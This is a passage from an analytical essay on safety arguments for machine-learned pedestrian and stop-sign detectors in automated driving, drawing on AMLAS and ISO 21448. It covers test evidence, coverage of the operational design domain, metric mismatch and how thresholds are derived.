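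The same recordings may not suit every purpose either. In AMLAS, the verification data are independent of the developers and deliberately include many difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog. These data are good for finding failures, but their average failure rate would overestimate the rate in ordinary driving. For Burton's direct measurement, the team must either use a second, representative set or weight the results by how common each condition is.

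### Using evidence for the wrong claim

Suppose the team adds noise to 10,000 frames of walking pedestrians, finds that 99.9% of the original detections remain, and cites this as evidence of generalisation. The argument fails at the step from the test data to the ODD, because none of the frames shows a wheelchair user. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the pedestrians the car must brake for, and the detector fails in 40% of encounters with them, those encounters alone produce 20 failures in every 10,000 pedestrian encounters. That is 20 times the limit, and more noise tests on the same frames would not reveal these failures.

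Suppose the team records 30,000 independent encounters in new cities without a failure, but its drivers clean the lens every morning. This is good evidence of generalisation to new streets, but it does not support the robustness claim, because the team recorded each scene through a clean lens and never tested small changes to the scene. If the lens is dirty in 1% of encounters in use, and the detector fails in 5% of those, dirt causes 5 failures in 10,000 encounters, which is five times the limit.

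Representative recordings would have included dirty lenses, but an average over them, like Pai's single error rate, would not show how the detector performs when a lens stays dirty all day.

Evidence for runtime measures can be misapplied in the same way. Suppose a longer test of 100,000 encounters produces 20 detector failures, 8 with unfamiliar pedestrians and 12 with degraded images, and the system passes if no more than 10 remain after a lidar check. The check catches 6 of the 8 failures with unfamiliar pedestrians, so its diagnostic coverage for them is 75%. Fog and dirt can affect lidar too, and the check catches only 3 of the 12 failures with degraded images. That leaves 11 failures, so the system fails. If the team applied the 75% figure to all 20 failures, it would count only 5 remaining and wrongly pass the system. For this reason, Burton wants teams to argue the effectiveness of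 runtime measures separately for each class of error.

### Can a team show that it has covered the ODD?

A common objection to such arguments is that nobody can prove the test data cover the whole ODD. Abrecht and colleagues agree that a complete description is impossible, because the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. Even a coarse description soon becomes large. AMLAS's stop-sign example uses six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, each with three or four settings, which makes 1,728 combinations. It requires images of every combination that can occur. Those images would still leave out any conditions that the experts had not listed.

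Burton and Herd warn that an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian can leave severe uncertainty in the safety argument for a pedestrian detector, or ignorance of characteristics that matter. They suggest requiring the system to detect all obstacles, whether human or not, restricting the environment, and collecting more observations once the system is in use. Detecting all obstacles avoids the need to define "pedestrian" but loses information, since a planner should predict that a person at the kerb will move and a litter bin will stay where it is.

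ISO 21448 partly answers this objection, because it requires acceptable remaining risk rather than complete coverage. But the team must still estimate the risk from situations it has never seen, and these estimates have wide margins of error even after thousands of encounters. Nolte and colleagues rightly add that the problem is not unique to AI, since hand-written driving software operates in the same open world, but this doesn't strengthen the evidence for a learned detector. The answer is most convincing for a narrow ODD, such as a shuttle on one fixed route, where the team can observe most of what happens. For a whole city, it depends heavily on monitoring after release.

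### Do the metrics track the hazard?

AMLAS's stop-sign example also shows how a safety requirement can weaken when a team translates it into a machine-learning metric. The safety requirement is to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which it is within 80 metres. The machine-learning requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. A detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames with no false alarms has an average precision of 0.90, so it meets the machine-learning requirement but misses twice as many frames as the safety requirement allows.

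Paterson and colleagues do say that a team must show that its chosen threshold satisfies the original safety requirements, and this check would expose the mismatch. The team should also calculate the 95% figure separately for each sign. If it instead pools equally many frames from each of 20 signs, a detector that finds 19 of the signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth scores 95%, and the car would drive past one stop sign in 20.

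Burton and Herd explain that more data can't solve this problem because a team can measure robustness with a narrow confidence interval and still not know whether the measured property is related to the hazard. When Lambertenghi and colleagues drove a real car with altered sensor data, steering errors on recordings predicted failures on the road only moderately well. The best response is to choose metrics close to the hazard, such as failed encounters instead of missed frames, and then check in closed-loop tests that a better score leads to fewer dangerous situations.

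### Where do the thresholds come from?

Paterson and colleagues suggest deriving the acceptable number of missed signs from the performance of a careful and competent human driver. They list other factors a team should consider, including the number of signs per 1,000 miles and the braking distance, but do not show how these lead to 95%. The invented limit of 1 in 10,000 for the pedestrian detector is derived from stated assumptions, but it is sensitive to them. If the car has to brake for a pedestrian every 50 kilometres instead of every 500, the limit becomes 1 in 100,000, and the team needs about ten times as many test encounters. Critics can at least see which assumption to challenge. Society has to judge how many collisions to tolerate, because tests cannot determine that number.

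Robustness thresholds are harder to justify, because a limit on image changes doesn't follow from an accident rate. For natural disturbances, the limit can come from the ODD. The pedestrian contract assumes visibility of at least 150 metres. At 150 metres, the haze formula gives a pedestrian 50 metres away 37% of her original contrast. The detector must therefore cope with all fog up to that density.

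In an illustrative fog test, Paterson and colleagues show a sign detector that meets its target up to a fog level of 0.5 on an abstract scale. They would accept this result if fog stays below that level in normal operation. The fog level has little practical meaning until someone converts it into visibility. If 0.5 means that fog removes half the contrast of a sign 80 metres away, visibility is about 350 metres, so the result would not cover an ODD that allows driving in visibility as low as 150 metres.

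Adversarial perturbations have no such natural limit. A limit of 2 or 8 brightness levels makes the mathematics manageable and keeps the change hard to see, but an attacker with a sticker doesn't have to stay within it. A team can prove that its detector is robust within that limit, but it can't derive the limit from the ODD or from accident statistics.
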